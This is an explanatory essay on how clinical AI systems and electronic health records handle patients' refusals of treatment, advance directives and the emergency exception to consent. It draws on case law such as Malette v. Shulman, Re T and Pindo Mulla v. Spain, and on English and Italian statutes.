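# How clinical AI should handle refusals, advance directives and emergency exceptions to consent

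## Consent, refusal and the clinical systems involved

Medical treatment ordinarily requires the patient's consent, and a patient who can consent can also refuse. Serious illness often takes away that ability just when a decision is needed. People can plan for this by recording which treatments they accept or refuse, or by naming someone to decide for them. The law also has an emergency exception, which permits treatment without consent when the patient cannot decide and waiting would cause serious harm. Hospitals store the paperwork with the patient's notes and orders in electronic health records (EHRs). AI systems now read those records, recommend treatment based on them and sometimes act on their own.

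In a hypothetical case, an ambulance brings an unconscious woman with severe pneumonia to an emergency department. Her heart is beating, but her oxygen level is falling, and within the hour she will probably need a ventilator, a machine that breathes for her through a tube in the windpipe. Her electronic health record contains a scanned document, signed some years ago, in which she refuses mechanical ventilation. The record also lists her as "full code", an entry a clinician made during an earlier hospital stay. It means that staff should attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if her heart stops. Her son is on his way. The hospital's software has already drafted a set of orders from her chart, including one for intubation, the placing of the breathing tube.

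Nobody in the room knows whether she still holds the view recorded in the scanned document. The "full code" entry may reflect a change of mind during her earlier stay, or it may be the hospital's default for anyone who has not asked for something else.

### Consent and refusal

Consent is agreement to a particular treatment, and refusal is declining it. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model statute that binds no one until a US state enacts it, covers both with the term "health-care decision". The term means approval or disapproval of a test, operation, drug or other care, and it includes a direction to provide, withhold or withdraw mechanical ventilation. A patient already on a ventilator can therefore ask staff to stop it. The American Medical Association, in its ethics opinion *Withholding or Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment*, sees no ethical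 difference between stopping a treatment and never starting it. Under the opinion, a patient with capacity has the right to decline any intervention, even when death is the expected result and whether or not the patient is terminally ill.

The case for so strong a right is that patients are better placed than doctors to judge what is worthwhile in their own lives. A doctor can estimate the odds that a ventilator will get this woman through pneumonia, but medical training doesn't equip the doctor to judge whether survival would be worth having for her if it meant, say, months in a nursing home.

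England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* bars anyone from treating a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise. Without that rule, a doctor who disagreed with a refusal could cite the refusal itself as proof of incapacity, and the right to refuse would protect only choices that doctors approved of. The legal test is whether the patient was able to make the decision. The rule carries a risk, because people sometimes refuse for bad reasons and those who die cannot reconsider.

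### Decision-making capacity

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular treatment decision at the time the patient has to make it. Under the Uniform Law Commission's test, the patient must be willing and able to communicate a decision, with technology or a supporter's help if necessary, and must understand its nature and consequences, including the main risks and benefits. *Determining mental capacity*, a British nursing journal's guide to the English statute, explains that a finding of incapacity also requires that the inability come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and that the test applies to one matter at one time.

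Capacity is specific to each decision because some decisions are more demanding than others. The commission's commentary gives the example of someone who knows that she wants her adult child to decide for her, and understands what that would mean, but cannot follow the risks and benefits of particular treatments. She may have capacity to appoint her child but not to give treatment instructions. Another patient might be able to accept food and fluids but not to make more complex choices. Capacity can also change over time. If an infection makes a patient delirious and then clears, the earlier finding of incapacity lapses and the patient is again presumed to have capacity under the Act.

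Unless a court has ruled, only a finding by a professional who has examined the patient in her current condition can displace the presumption. A diagnosis or a prescription is not such a finding. If a model infers from "dementia" in a problem list that a patient cannot refuse treatment, it does so without the required examination. The model could not carry out the examination itself, because the Act allows only health professionals to make the finding.

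The woman in the emergency department is unconscious, so she clearly lacks capacity for every decision. If she wakes and can follow the discussion, what she says then overrides the scanned advance directive. Under the AMA's guidance, a directive never takes precedence over the present wishes of a patient with capacity.

### Directives and surrogates

An advance directive is a statement a patient makes, while she has capacity, of which treatments she accepts or refuses, or who should decide for her, if she loses capacity. Talebreza and Widera (2015), in *Advance Directives*, distinguish a living will, which states treatment preferences, from the appointment of an agent, which names a decision-maker. On many forms, this appointment is called a health care proxy or power of attorney. One document often contains both a living will and an appointment.

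A directive has authority only if it is valid and applicable. It is valid if the patient made it properly and has not revoked it, and applicable if it covers the treatment and circumstances at hand. Revocation can leave very little trace. Under the Uniform Law Commission's Act, a later instruction revokes an earlier one to the extent that they conflict, and the later instruction can be spoken. The "full code" entry therefore does not show whether the woman revoked her refusal. She did if she told a doctor during her last stay that she would now accept a ventilator, but not if a clinician made the entry without asking her.

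It can also be hard to decide whether a directive applies to the patient's current condition. Talebreza and Widera discuss a man of 70, unconscious on a ventilator, whose directive asks for life-sustaining treatment. He wrote it seven years earlier, when he was much healthier. They would let his wife, who is his agent, depart from the directive if following it would conflict with his values. That seems humane in his case, but the same latitude would let a relative consent to treatment that a patient had refused in writing, which is presumably what the patient wanted to prevent.

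A surrogate decides for a patient who lacks capacity, and may be an agent the patient appointed, a relative the law selects by default, or a guardian whom a court has authorised to make health decisions. Under the usual standard, substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. The woman's son is her agent only if she signed a document appointing him. Otherwise, whether he can decide for her depends on state law. Being listed as her emergency contact does not give him that authority. National POLST (2025), which publishes a widely used US order form, warns on the form that listing an emergency contact there confers no authority to decide.

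### Documents and orders

A living will records what a patient wants, while an order is a clinician's instruction to other staff. The AMA's *Advance directives* (2022) tells doctors to turn treatment decisions into orders in the medical record, including orders not to intubate. The woman has a directive but no such order. The table sets out the five kinds of record that matter most.

| Record | Who makes it | When it takes effect | Can emergency staff act on it directly? |
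|---|---|---|---|
| Living will | The patient, while she has capacity | When she lacks capacity and the circumstances it describes arise | Often not; a clinician usually has to interpret it and write orders |
| Appointment of an agent | The patient, in a signed document | Usually when she lacks capacity | Not by itself; staff need a decision from the agent |
| DNR order | A clinician, after discussion with the patient or surrogate | When the heart or breathing stops | Yes, where the order is active; ambulance crews need a form or bracelet that their state recognises |
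| Code status entry | A clinician, in the EHR | When the heart or breathing stops during that hospital stay | Yes, during that stay; an old entry needs fresh confirmation |
| Portable medical order | A clinician, with the patient or surrogate | Once signed, in any care setting | Yes |

The last column simplifies guidance that differs between sources. National POLST's *Who is a POLST form for?* tells patients that "no", emergency responders cannot use an advance directive, while MSD Manuals' *Differences Between Advance Directives and POLST* says that directives generally do not apply to emergency care. The *National Model EMS Clinical Guidelines* (2022) from NASEMSO, the association of state ambulance officials, include advance directives among the documents that crews may honour, but caution that they frequently do not cover sudden or possibly temporary conditions. *Do not resuscitate (DNR)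 emergency medical services (EMS) protocol variation* (2025) confirms that local rules also differ across US states and cities.

A DNR order means staff should not attempt CPR, but it does not by itself refuse other treatment. The AMA's *Orders Not to Attempt Resuscitation (DNAR)* bases decisions about antibiotics, dialysis and symptom relief on the patient's separate wishes. NASEMSO tells crews to give standard treatment to a patient with a DNR order who has a pulse and is breathing. If a patient has a do-not-intubate instruction, crews are to give full treatment except for what the document specifically prohibits. The woman's refusal resembles a do-not-intubate instruction because she has refused one machine, and nothing in the scan rules out oxygen, antibiotics or intensive care.

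Her "full code" entry does not directly contradict the scan while her heart is beating, because code status covers only what to do if it stops. If it does stop, the two conflict, since resuscitation normally involves ventilation. On the National POLST form, "Yes CPR" includes mechanical ventilation and requires the signer to choose full treatment for other emergencies too. The form has no standard option for a patient who wants chest compressions but no ventilator.

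A portable medical order is a clinician-signed order on life-sustaining treatment that goes with the patient between settings. The best-known example is the POLST form, which is meant for people who are already seriously ill or frail. If the woman had one, she could have chosen "selective treatments" in the section for patients who still have a pulse. This option allows antibiotics and fluids but avoids intensive care and the ventilator if possible, and the ambulance crew could have followed it at her home. The form does not expire, and the newest valid version replaces earlier ones. An old code status is less reliable. Cottage Health's *Glossary of Terms*, written for one hospital group's patients, says that code status should be reviewed at each new admission with patients who have capacity, but this woman cannot take part in a review.

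### Systems that display, recommend and act

Some software only displays or summarises a patient's wishes. It might find the scan among hundreds of pages and note it at the top of the chart, and a clinician then decides what to do. Other software recommends treatment. The program that drafted the woman's orders is of this kind, because the orders take effect only when a doctor signs them. A system that acts would, for example, place the order or call the intubation team itself.

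The best-known US classification draws its lines elsewhere. The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, an appendix to the association's catalogue of codes for medical services, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. By LW Consulting's *AI in Healthcare*, a summary of the latest revision, assistive software identifies relevant information that a clinician must interpret, and augmentative software produces outputs such as risk scores. An earlier version of the appendix split autonomous software into three levels:

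- Level I software draws conclusions and offers options, which a clinician must act on.
- Level II software initiates a diagnosis or treatment, with an alert or a chance to override it.
- Level III software initiates treatment, and a clinician who disagrees has to take the initiative to contest it.

On that scale, the order-drafting program could count as autonomous at Level I even though it does nothing until somebody signs the order. For a patient who has refused treatment, the more useful distinction is whether treatment begins if nobody intervenes.

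A doctor's signature protects the woman only if the doctor has time to check the orders. The US Food and Drug Administration addresses this problem in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on which decision-support programs it regulates as medical devices. One criterion is whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency thinks software for time-critical decisions may fail that criterion, though it has not said when a decision becomes time-critical. The National Law Review adds that the agency will consider how automated the software is. The woman's doctor has only minutes and may well sign a tidy set of orders that doesn't mention the scan, in effect letting the program make a decision it was only supposed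 to recommend.

Surprisingly, the literature has mostly not examined how clinical AI should handle consent in emergency medicine. Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, list the difficulty of obtaining consent among the features that distinguish emergency care, and they judge most of the ethical discussion they reviewed to be cursory.

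### Two opposite errors

Staff might put the woman on a ventilator although her refusal still stands, or withhold a ventilator that she now wants. Both are forms of discordance, meaning that the patient's wishes, the documents, the active order and the staff's actions do not all match.

Software can contribute to unwanted treatment, or to the withholding of wanted treatment, without inventing anything. Suppose a patient's record contains a scanned advance directive refusing ventilation. If a summary lists her as "full code" and omits the directive, she may be ventilated against her wishes. If the summary reads "patient declines life support", it overstates her refusal, and clinicians might also withhold antibiotics or dialysis. Even an accurate summary of the directive will still mislead clinicians if she revoked it last year.

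Emergency practice leans towards treatment when the facts are unclear. NASEMSO tells crews to begin CPR and then call a physician for direction. NAEMSP's *End of Life* (2025), teaching slides from the US association of ambulance physicians, gives the same advice and notes that the hospital can stop the resuscitation later. *AMA Code Says* (2018) applies this reasoning beyond CPR, saying that physicians should provide medically appropriate urgent care if a directive is not readily available in an emergency. They can withdraw that care once they learn that the patient would have refused it, whereas a death from withheld treatment is irreversible.

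This is a good argument for acting when there is doubt, but it does not justify ventilating a patient whose refusal staff have read and confirmed. It can also make overtreatment seem less harmful than it is. By the time someone switches off the ventilator, the woman has already undergone the treatment she refused, and her son may have had to ask for it to be withdrawn.

A program that reads patient records can wrongly withhold treatment because of an outdated refusal, or it can miss a current one. A designer can reduce either error by accepting more of the other. For example, a program that ignored all scanned documents would never withhold treatment because of an outdated scan, but it would miss every refusal that exists only as a scan. A single accuracy score can hide this tradeoff, particularly if few of the test patients have refused anything, so a hospital testing such a program needs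 to count the two errors separately.

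## When the law lets doctors treat without consent

If the woman with pneumonia had left no paperwork, her doctors could lawfully ventilate her straight away under the emergency exception. Her scanned refusal makes it less clear whether they may, and courts have disagreed about how far such a document binds a doctor.

### The conditions for treating without consent

A doctor who treats a patient without consent ordinarily commits battery, a civil wrong for which the patient can sue even if the treatment was skilful and helped her. The emergency exception removes that liability when several conditions are all met. The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) gives a good short account of them, borrowing from an American textbook on tort law.

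The patient must be unable to decide. An unconscious patient plainly is, but drink, drugs or shock can also take away the capacity of someone who is talking and objecting. LSU Law's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?*, a page from an American law school's guide, describes a very drunk man who arrived at a Rhode Island hospital after a car accident. Doctors wanted to test for internal bleeding by flushing fluid through his abdomen. He became belligerent and tried to leave, so they restrained and sedated him and did the test. In 1993 the state's supreme court accepted the emergency exception as a valid defence, which means the exception can cover tests to find out whether an incapable patient needs treatment. The finding of incapacity matters a great deal in such cases, because the same behaviour from a sober man would have been a refusal of care.

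Another condition is that nobody with legal authority to decide for the patient can do so in time. Spanish law adds a duty to consult relatives when circumstances permit. In *Re T* (1992), the senior judge in England's Court of Appeal, Lord Donaldson, said that relatives had no power to give or refuse consent in an emergency, correcting a belief among doctors that they needed the next of kin's consent. He still saw a reason to ask relatives if the delay would do no harm, because they might know that the patient had refused treatment.

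Waiting for consent must threaten serious harm, though the threshold varies by state. LSU Law's *The Emergency Exception* reports that the narrowest state definitions require a threat to "life or limb", while many states include serious permanent injury. Hawaii's statute, which MDedge's *Informed Consent* quotes, is looser: it does not require informed consent for emergency treatment when getting it is not "reasonably feasible" without harm to the patient's health. The quoted sentence sets no minimum degree of harm beyond the word "emergency".

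The doctor may do only what the emergency requires. MDedge contrasts two old cases about surgeons who went beyond what the patient had agreed to. One surgeon was not liable for draining ovarian cysts he found while removing an appendix. Another was liable for operating on the left ear when he had consent for the right, because the left ear didn't need urgent treatment. If doctors ventilate the woman tonight under the emergency exception, they can't rely on it next week for an operation that can wait while they find someone who can decide for her.

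Finally, the doctor must not know of a refusal. This condition comes from the reasoning behind the exception and is not in Hawaii's sentence. A program that used that sentence as its only rule would apply the exception to any unconscious patient in danger, whatever her directive said.

### Why a known refusal defeats the exception

Lawyers often describe the exception as implied consent. An unconscious patient has not agreed to treatment, but the law presumes that she would, because a reasonable person would want emergency care. LSU Law notes that this presumption holds only while the patient has not put staff on notice that she refuses. In *Malette*, Justice Robins thought it more accurate to say that necessity gives the doctor a privilege to act. On either theory, the doctor relies on a guess about what people in general want, which is sensible when the patient is a stranger but unnecessary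 once the doctor knows what this patient wants.

LSU Law's *Refusal of Care* advises a doctor who disagrees with a patient's refusal to challenge it in court at the time. A doctor who instead waits until the patient loses consciousness and then treats her commits battery. Most of the difficult cases are therefore about whether the doctor knew of a refusal and whether it covered what happened next.

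### A card in a purse

In June 1979 an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, aged 57, to a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, unconscious after a collision that had killed her husband. In her purse a nurse found a card written in French, signed but not dated or witnessed. On it Mrs Malette identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood "under any circumstances", while accepting alternatives such as saline. When her blood pressure dropped, the emergency doctor, David Shulman, transfused her himself, knowing what was on the card. Her daughter arrived about three hours later and told him to stop, but he refused. Mrs Malette recovered and sued him.

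Shulman doubted the patient's card because he did not know whether she had changed her religion since signing it, whether her family had pressed her to sign, whether she had understood the risks, or whether she would have changed her mind on hearing that she might be about to die. These are fair questions, but a doctor could ask them about almost any advance refusal. The trial judge found his doubts honest but "not rationally founded on the evidence before him", and the Ontario Court of Appeal agreed. The card clearly ruled out a single treatment that lay people understand, and she had evidently intended it for a situation like this one. She still carried it, which was some evidence that she still meant it.

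Shulman also argued that a refusal counts only if a doctor has first explained the risks. The court replied that the lack of advice could not cancel instructions meant for occasions when advice is impossible. But it said he could have treated her like any other emergency patient if there had been evidence that the card did not express her true wishes.

In an MDedge column's example of such evidence, an unconscious motorcyclist with a ruptured spleen has an old, wrinkled card in his wallet refusing blood, but someone has drawn a diagonal line across the refusal. The column advises transfusing him because the line reasonably suggests that he withdrew it. Software that converts a scanned card into plain text could easily lose the line. The woman's "full code" entry might also count as evidence of a change of mind, but if it is the hospital's default setting, her doctors have no better grounds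 for doubt than Shulman had.

### A signed form that proved little

*Re T* is an example of real grounds for doubting a refusal. Miss T was about 20 and 34 weeks pregnant when she was in a road accident, and she developed pneumonia. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T had never joined the faith. In hospital, while on an opioid painkiller, she spent time alone with her mother and then told a nurse that she did not want a blood transfusion, though nobody had proposed one. Later she asked a doctor whether staff could use "other things", such as sugar solutions. The doctor said they could, but that the alternatives carried oxygen less well, and added that transfusions were not often needed after a Caesarean. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had read or explained to her.

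The baby was stillborn and Miss T went into intensive care on a ventilator. Her father and her boyfriend asked a court to allow a transfusion. The trial judge found that she had been capable of refusing but, according to The Independent's *Law report*, held that her refusal did not cover the emergency that followed. The Court of Appeal upheld the treatment. According to Global Health Rights' summary, *In re T*, the appeal judges also found enough evidence to conclude that she had not been in a fit state to decide and that her mother had unduly influenced her.

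In *Re T (An Adult) (Consent to Medical Treatment)*, Lord Donaldson began from an absolute right to refuse treatment, for any reason or none. But he said an advance refusal binds the doctor only if it is "clearly established and applicable in the circumstances", which he called "two major 'ifs'". He also wanted doctors to ask whether the patient's capacity at the time matched the gravity of the decision.

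None of this contradicts *Malette*, because Shulman had speculated about family pressure and about what his patient understood, whereas the doctors in *Re T* had witnesses to both. Hardly any of that evidence was on the form, so a person or machine that saw only the paperwork would have found a signed refusal countersigned by a midwife.

The witnesses were not wholly reliable either. The doctor who had spoken to Miss T told the judge in a late-night telephone call that she had been drowsy and not fully rational, and the judge authorised the first transfusion on that basis. Within two days, the doctor testified that Miss T had been capable of understanding what she signed.

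### American courts that wanted a decision in the moment

Darrell Dorone, a 22-year-old Jehovah's Witness, suffered a head injury in a car accident in 1984. A helicopter took him, unconscious, to a hospital in Pennsylvania. His parents consented to brain surgery but not to blood. After a telephone hearing, a judge appointed the hospital's administrator as temporary guardian, and the administrator consented to transfusion. The family appealed, and in *In re Estate of Dorone* (1987), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the orders. The court said that in an emergency, "nothing less than a fully conscious contemporaneous decision by the patient" could outweigh evidence of medical necessity.

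The result is defensible as a response to parents speaking for an unconscious adult, but the test goes much further than the case needed. An unconscious patient cannot make a contemporaneous decision, so under a literal reading of the test, no advance refusal could count in an emergency.

In *Werth v. Taylor* (1991), the Michigan Court of Appeals came close to that reading. Cindy Werth, also a Jehovah's Witness, signed a form refusing blood when she preregistered to give birth to twins, and her husband signed another when she was admitted. She bled after the delivery. Before a minor operation to stop the bleeding, her doctor asked whether the couple would accept blood, and they said no. By the couple's account, the doctor called the operation routine and mentioned death only jokingly. Mrs Werth's condition became dangerous while she was under general anaesthetic. The anaesthesiologist, Michael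 Taylor, was told that she was a Jehovah's Witness, replied with something like "that may be, but she needs the blood", and gave her the transfusion.

The court threw out her claim for battery. It held that her refusals were neither contemporaneous nor informed, because she had made them before her life was in danger. The refusals were somewhat ambiguous, since her husband had told the doctor that he did not want her to have blood but did not want her to die, and the doctor found his answers "wishy-washy". A court could have reasoned, like the trial judge in *Re T*, that the couple had refused blood only for a routine procedure.

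The requirement of a contemporaneous refusal is much harder to defend. Mrs Werth could not refuse at the critical moment because she was under a general anaesthetic. She did not expect to be in danger because, on her evidence, her doctor had told her there was no problem, and that reassurance became a reason to disregard what she had signed.

Pennsylvania's intermediate appeal court later narrowed *Dorone* in *In re Maria Isabel Duran*, which FindLaw reproduces. Maria Duran chose a liver transplant centre because it could operate without transfusion. She refused blood in writing, even if her doctors believed nothing else would save her, gave staff copies just before surgery, and appointed a friend to speak for her. When she fell into a coma, her husband, who did not share her faith, persuaded a judge to make him emergency guardian. The friend was not notified of the hearing. Duran received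 blood but died. The appeal court held that the judge should have followed her instructions.

The court distinguished *Dorone* because her written wishes were clear. But Dorone had reportedly signed a medical alert card refusing blood, and the same court had held in his case that producing the card would not have changed the result. In Ontario, by contrast, a doctor was held liable for giving blood to a patient who carried a card refusing it.

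### Pindo Mulla v. Spain

Rosa Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness, did nearly everything a patient can do to record a refusal. In August 2017, facing surgery for a fibroid (a growth in the womb), she signed an advance directive before three witnesses. She refused blood transfusions "under any circumstances", accepted all treatment without blood, and named two friends as representatives, with their telephone numbers. She filed the directive with her region's register, and it was also in the national register. Doctors at her local hospital in Soria could open the regional register through their records system. She also carried a signed power of attorney to the same effect.

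In June 2018 she began to bleed heavily, and her haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, fell to about a third of its earlier level. On the evening of 6 June she signed a refusal of transfusion on the Soria hospital's consent form. The next day a haematologist recorded that she "consciously refuses any transfusion". The hospital then sent her by ambulance to La Paz hospital in Madrid, about 240 kilometres away, because La Paz was known for treating patients without transfusions.

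Three anaesthetists at La Paz hospital faxed a duty judge to ask how to proceed while the patient was on her way there, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024).

| | What the doctors told the judge | What the records held |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A Jehovah's Witness from Soria, with no name or age | Her name, on the forms she had signed |
| What she refused | "All types of treatment" | Blood transfusion only |
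| How she refused | Verbally | In a signed hospital form, a registered directive and a power of attorney |
| Her capacity | Nothing | Conscious, orientated and cooperative in the ambulance |
| Who could speak for her | Nothing | Two named representatives |

So the judge heard nothing about the directive. She consulted a forensic doctor, who had only the fax and pointed out that nobody knew whether the patient could consent. A prosecutor found no "reliable evidence" of a refusal. One hour after the fax, the judge authorised whatever medical or surgical measures were needed to save the patient's life.

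Ms Pindo Mulla arrived fully alert by the standard scale of consciousness. Nobody told her about the order, followed the usual consent procedure or consulted the national register. She believed she was about to have a procedure to block the arteries feeding the fibroid, but surgeons removed her womb under general anaesthetic and gave her three transfusions. She did not repeat her refusal on arrival, but she had explained her position to a La Paz doctor by telephone during the journey.

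The fax was a bad summary that exaggerated a dying woman's refusal. This led to unwanted treatment, rather than the neglect one might expect, because the judge had to choose between authorising everything and leaving her untreated. Nobody asked the judge whether to authorise surgery without blood.

On appeal, a Spanish court held that a refusal had to be in writing and that the copy of the hospital form before it lacked the patient's signature. (The hospital later supplied a signed copy.) The court also held that her directive did not apply because she had been capable of deciding for herself at the time, but the doctors had not asked her. Together, the two findings left her no way to refuse.

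In Pindo Mulla v. Spain (2024), all seventeen judges of the European Court of Human Rights' Grand Chamber found that Spain had violated the right to respect for private life of a Jehovah's Witness who was given blood transfusions she had refused. The court held that, in an emergency, a refusal of life-saving treatment must come from someone with capacity who understands its consequences. The refusal must be clear, specific and unambiguous, it must represent the patient's current position, and the medical staff must know of it. If there are reasonable grounds to doubt any of these points, doctors may treat, but they must first make reasonable efforts to resolve the doubt. If doubt remains, the duty to protect the patient's life takes priority.

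The duty to make reasonable efforts goes beyond *Malette*, where the nurse had already found the card. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances, so faster searches arguably raise the standard. A team with ten minutes and a telephone might be excused for missing a directive in another region's register, but a team whose software could open that register in seconds would be harder to excuse.

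The European Court of Human Rights found fault with the decision-making process, which left out essential information. It did not rule that the transfusions themselves were wrong. It also allowed each state to decide whether advance directives bind doctors. Of 39 other European states it surveyed, 17 formally recognised directives, 7 respected earlier refusals without detailed rules, and 15 had no specific provisions. But a state that sets up a binding system on which patients rely has to make it work.

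Two judges thought the reasoning too paternalistic. Eight worried more that emergency doctors might hesitate to treat if every transfusion that later proved unwanted were a violation.

### Validity and applicability in England and Italy

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 turned Lord Donaldson's two "ifs" into statutory tests. Under section 24, an adult with capacity can refuse a specified treatment in advance, in everyday language. The refusal can be spoken for most treatments, but for life-sustaining treatment section 25 requires the patient to put it in writing, state that it applies even if her life is at risk, and sign it before a witness, who also signs. Someone else may sign for her at her direction.

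A refusal is not valid if she has withdrawn it, has later given an attorney power over the same treatment, or has done anything else "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision. It is not applicable in any of these situations:

- She still has capacity to decide for herself.
- The proposed treatment is not the one she specified.
- Circumstances she specified are absent.
- There are reasonable grounds to believe that she did not anticipate the present circumstances and that they would have affected her decision.

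Suppose the woman with pneumonia refused ventilation after a doctor told her she had a fatal muscle disease, and the diagnosis later proved wrong. Her refusal would still be properly signed and witnessed, but it would probably not apply.

Section 26 gives a valid and applicable advance refusal the same force as one the patient makes when treatment is proposed. Clinicians are not liable for treating a patient unless they are satisfied that such a refusal exists, and they are not liable for withholding treatment if they reasonably believe that one exists. While a court considers a dispute, staff may give life-sustaining treatment and prevent serious deterioration.

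The section gives clinicians who treat generous protection, since it does not say that their doubt about a refusal has to be reasonable. Shulman honestly doubted Mrs Malette's card, so in England today he might well escape liability. In any case, her card would fail the formal test because it was not witnessed. Strict formalities make a refusal easier for both people and software to check, but they disadvantage patients who make their wishes clear in the wrong form.

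Italy's 2017 law on advance directives (Law 219/2017) requires doctors, in principle, to follow a patient's directive. They may set it aside, wholly or in part, if it is plainly incongruous, if it does not correspond to the patient's current condition, or if treatments now exist that she could not have foreseen when she signed and that offer a real prospect of improving her life. The doctor needs the agreement of the patient's appointed representative, and a judge settles disagreements between them.

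Under the English test, unforeseen circumstances count only if they would have changed the patient's mind. Italy's exception for new treatments has no such requirement, so a doctor could use it to override a patient who would have refused the new treatment too. But Italy also requires the agreement of the patient's representative, if the patient has appointed one, which is a useful check that England lacks. In Germany, the representative has a similar role and must assess whether the directive fits the patient's present situation, according to *Towards a European End-of-Life Regulation* (Orsini, Cioffi and colleagues, 2025).

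### What a patient can recover

Mrs Malette received 20,000 Canadian dollars for mental distress, although the trial judge thought the transfusions might well have saved her life. Ms Pindo Mulla asked for €45,000 and received €12,000 plus her costs. The eight judges who worried about emergency doctors would have given her no compensation beyond the finding that Spain had violated her rights.

American patients can fare worse. In *Anderson v. St. Francis-St. George Hospital* (1996), the Ohio Supreme Court ruled on the case of Edward Winter, 82, who had agreed with his doctor that staff should not resuscitate him. A nurse restarted his heart with an electric shock anyway. Days later he had a stroke that left him partly paralysed, and he lived for nearly two more years. His estate sought damages for the suffering and expense of that time. The court refused to treat continued life as a compensable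 injury. It allowed only nominal (token) damages for a battery that did no physical harm in itself.

The Ohio court faced a real difficulty, because awarding damages for survival means comparing life with death. But its ruling leaves patients with almost no remedy when doctors violate their right to refuse treatment. Not every state has followed Ohio. In *Doctors Hospital of Augusta v. Alicea* (2016), Georgia's supreme court refused to grant immunity at an early stage of the case to doctors who had put a woman on a ventilator without consulting the granddaughter she had appointed to decide for her.

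A hospital faces far more legal risk from wrongly withholding treatment than from wrongly giving it. LSU Law gives the example of a seriously ill child whom a neighbour brings to an emergency department while the parents are away. If staff treat the child and there was no emergency, a jury is unlikely to award much for beneficial care given in good faith. If they wait for consent and the child dies, they will have to explain the law of consent to a jury considering the child's death. LSU Law advises being liberal about treating when nobody has refused. Because of the same difference in risk, hospitals are also tempted to treat patients despite a refusal.

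Courts have tried to make it safe to honour a refusal. In *Malette*, Justice Robins said that a doctor who respected a card refusing blood could not be liable to the patient's family, because patients who carry one must accept the consequences. Australian Emergency Law's *Refusing consent* (2017) describes a case in which a Pennsylvania hospital honoured a woman's refusal of blood after a Caesarean and she died. Her husband sued over the quality of her care but did not argue that staff should have ignored the refusal, and the trial court found for the hospital.

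Michigan has gone further against patients. A person there cannot recover damages for harm she could reasonably have avoided. Courthouse News reports that the courts applied this rule to a woman who died after refusing blood. Her family argued that negligent care had created the need for a transfusion, but the trial judge called her refusal "objectively unreasonable" and barred damages for her death, and an appeal court agreed. The same issue returned in *Higgs v. St. John Providence* (2021), which the State Bar of Michigan summarises. It is odd to protect a patient's right to refuse treatment for any reason and then penalise her family because a court finds her refusal unreasonable.

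A hospital that treats a patient who has refused may owe only token damages, while one that wrongly withholds treatment can face a claim for a death. A hospital that tuned its software to minimise legal costs would therefore let it miss refusals, so the threat of lawsuits is a poor safeguard against that error.

### Research without consent

The US Food and Drug Administration has a separate rule for emergency research, 21 CFR 50.24. It allows trials of treatments for conditions such as cardiac arrest, in which patients cannot consent and there is no time to find someone who can consent for them. The condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and participants must stand to benefit directly. Researchers must consult the communities where the trial will run and publicise it beforehand. While the treatment could still work, they must try to reach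 a legal representative or, failing that, a relative who can object.

These safeguards go beyond the ordinary exception because most people would want emergency treatment, but it is much less clear that they would want to be in an experiment. Some trials therefore let people opt out in advance by wearing a bracelet or joining a list. Like Mrs Malette's card, a bracelet protects people only if they have it on them when staff look.

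### The legal conditions as questions

The exact wording varies by jurisdiction, but these are the questions a doctor has to answer before treating an unconscious patient without consent.

| Question | Who or what can answer it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient lack capacity for this decision now? | Human judgment | Someone has to examine her; old diagnoses are only background |
| Can anyone with authority decide in time? | Both | The record may hold a name and number, but staff must call and judge how long they can wait |
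| Would delay cause serious harm? | Human judgment | Test results inform the answer but do not settle it |
| Can any part of the treatment wait? | Human judgment | It depends on her condition and on the alternatives |
| Is there a refusal on file or in a register? | Record | A search can find one, but an empty result does not prove that none exists |
| Does it meet the formal requirements? | Record, mostly | Signatures, witnesses and required statements are visible on the page |
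| Did she make it freely, with capacity and understanding? | Human judgment | The form in *Re T* revealed almost nothing about this |
| Has she withdrawn it or acted against it? | Both | A later document may show it, but a spoken change of mind may not appear anywhere |
| Does it cover this treatment? | Both | "No blood" is easy to match; "no heroic measures" needs interpretation |
| Did she anticipate circumstances like these? | Human judgment | The answer depends on what she knew and valued when she made it |
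| Is there evidence for doubting it, or only a possibility? | Human judgment | The record can supply evidence, but someone has to weigh it |
| For a research trial, has she opted out? | Both | Staff can search a list, but someone has to look for a bracelet |

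## How electronic records store a patient's wishes

A doctor can answer some of these questions from the record, but only if somebody entered the answer in a form that a person or a program can find. Suppose that some years ago the woman with pneumonia told her family doctor she wanted no mechanical ventilation, except short-term after surgery. Her records could now hold that wish as a doctor's note, a scanned form, a structured entry and an order, and each version may leave out something different.

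### From a conversation to an order

The conversation held the most information. The patient might have explained that her sister spent six weeks on a ventilator before dying, but that she herself wouldn't mind a night on one after a hip operation. A listener could tell roughly from this what she meant by "short-term" and make a decent guess about cases nobody raised.

Her doctor then typed a note, perhaps "declines mech vent exc. short-term post-op". The note includes the treatment and the exception but doesn't mention the sister. It is also free text from one of many visits, stored in software that the hospital may not be able to open.

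Januário (2026), in *Level of Practice and Alignment With the European Electronic Health Record Exchange*, analysed 30 survey responses about European health records. Only 46% of the fields in patient summaries and 28% of those in hospital discharge reports were structured, meaning that software keeps the value in a defined place. Many of the others were free text or missing. The sample is small and the figures are not specific to directives, but a patient's wishes are harder to put into fields than a blood test result.

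A scan of a patient's signed form preserves the patient's and witnesses' signatures and anything the patient wrote in the margin, which a court may later need to see. But the scan is an image, so a search for "ventilator" will miss it unless someone has typed in the text or a program has extracted it. Whoever uploads the scan also has to choose a label, and a refusal filed under "correspondence" is hard to find in a hurry.

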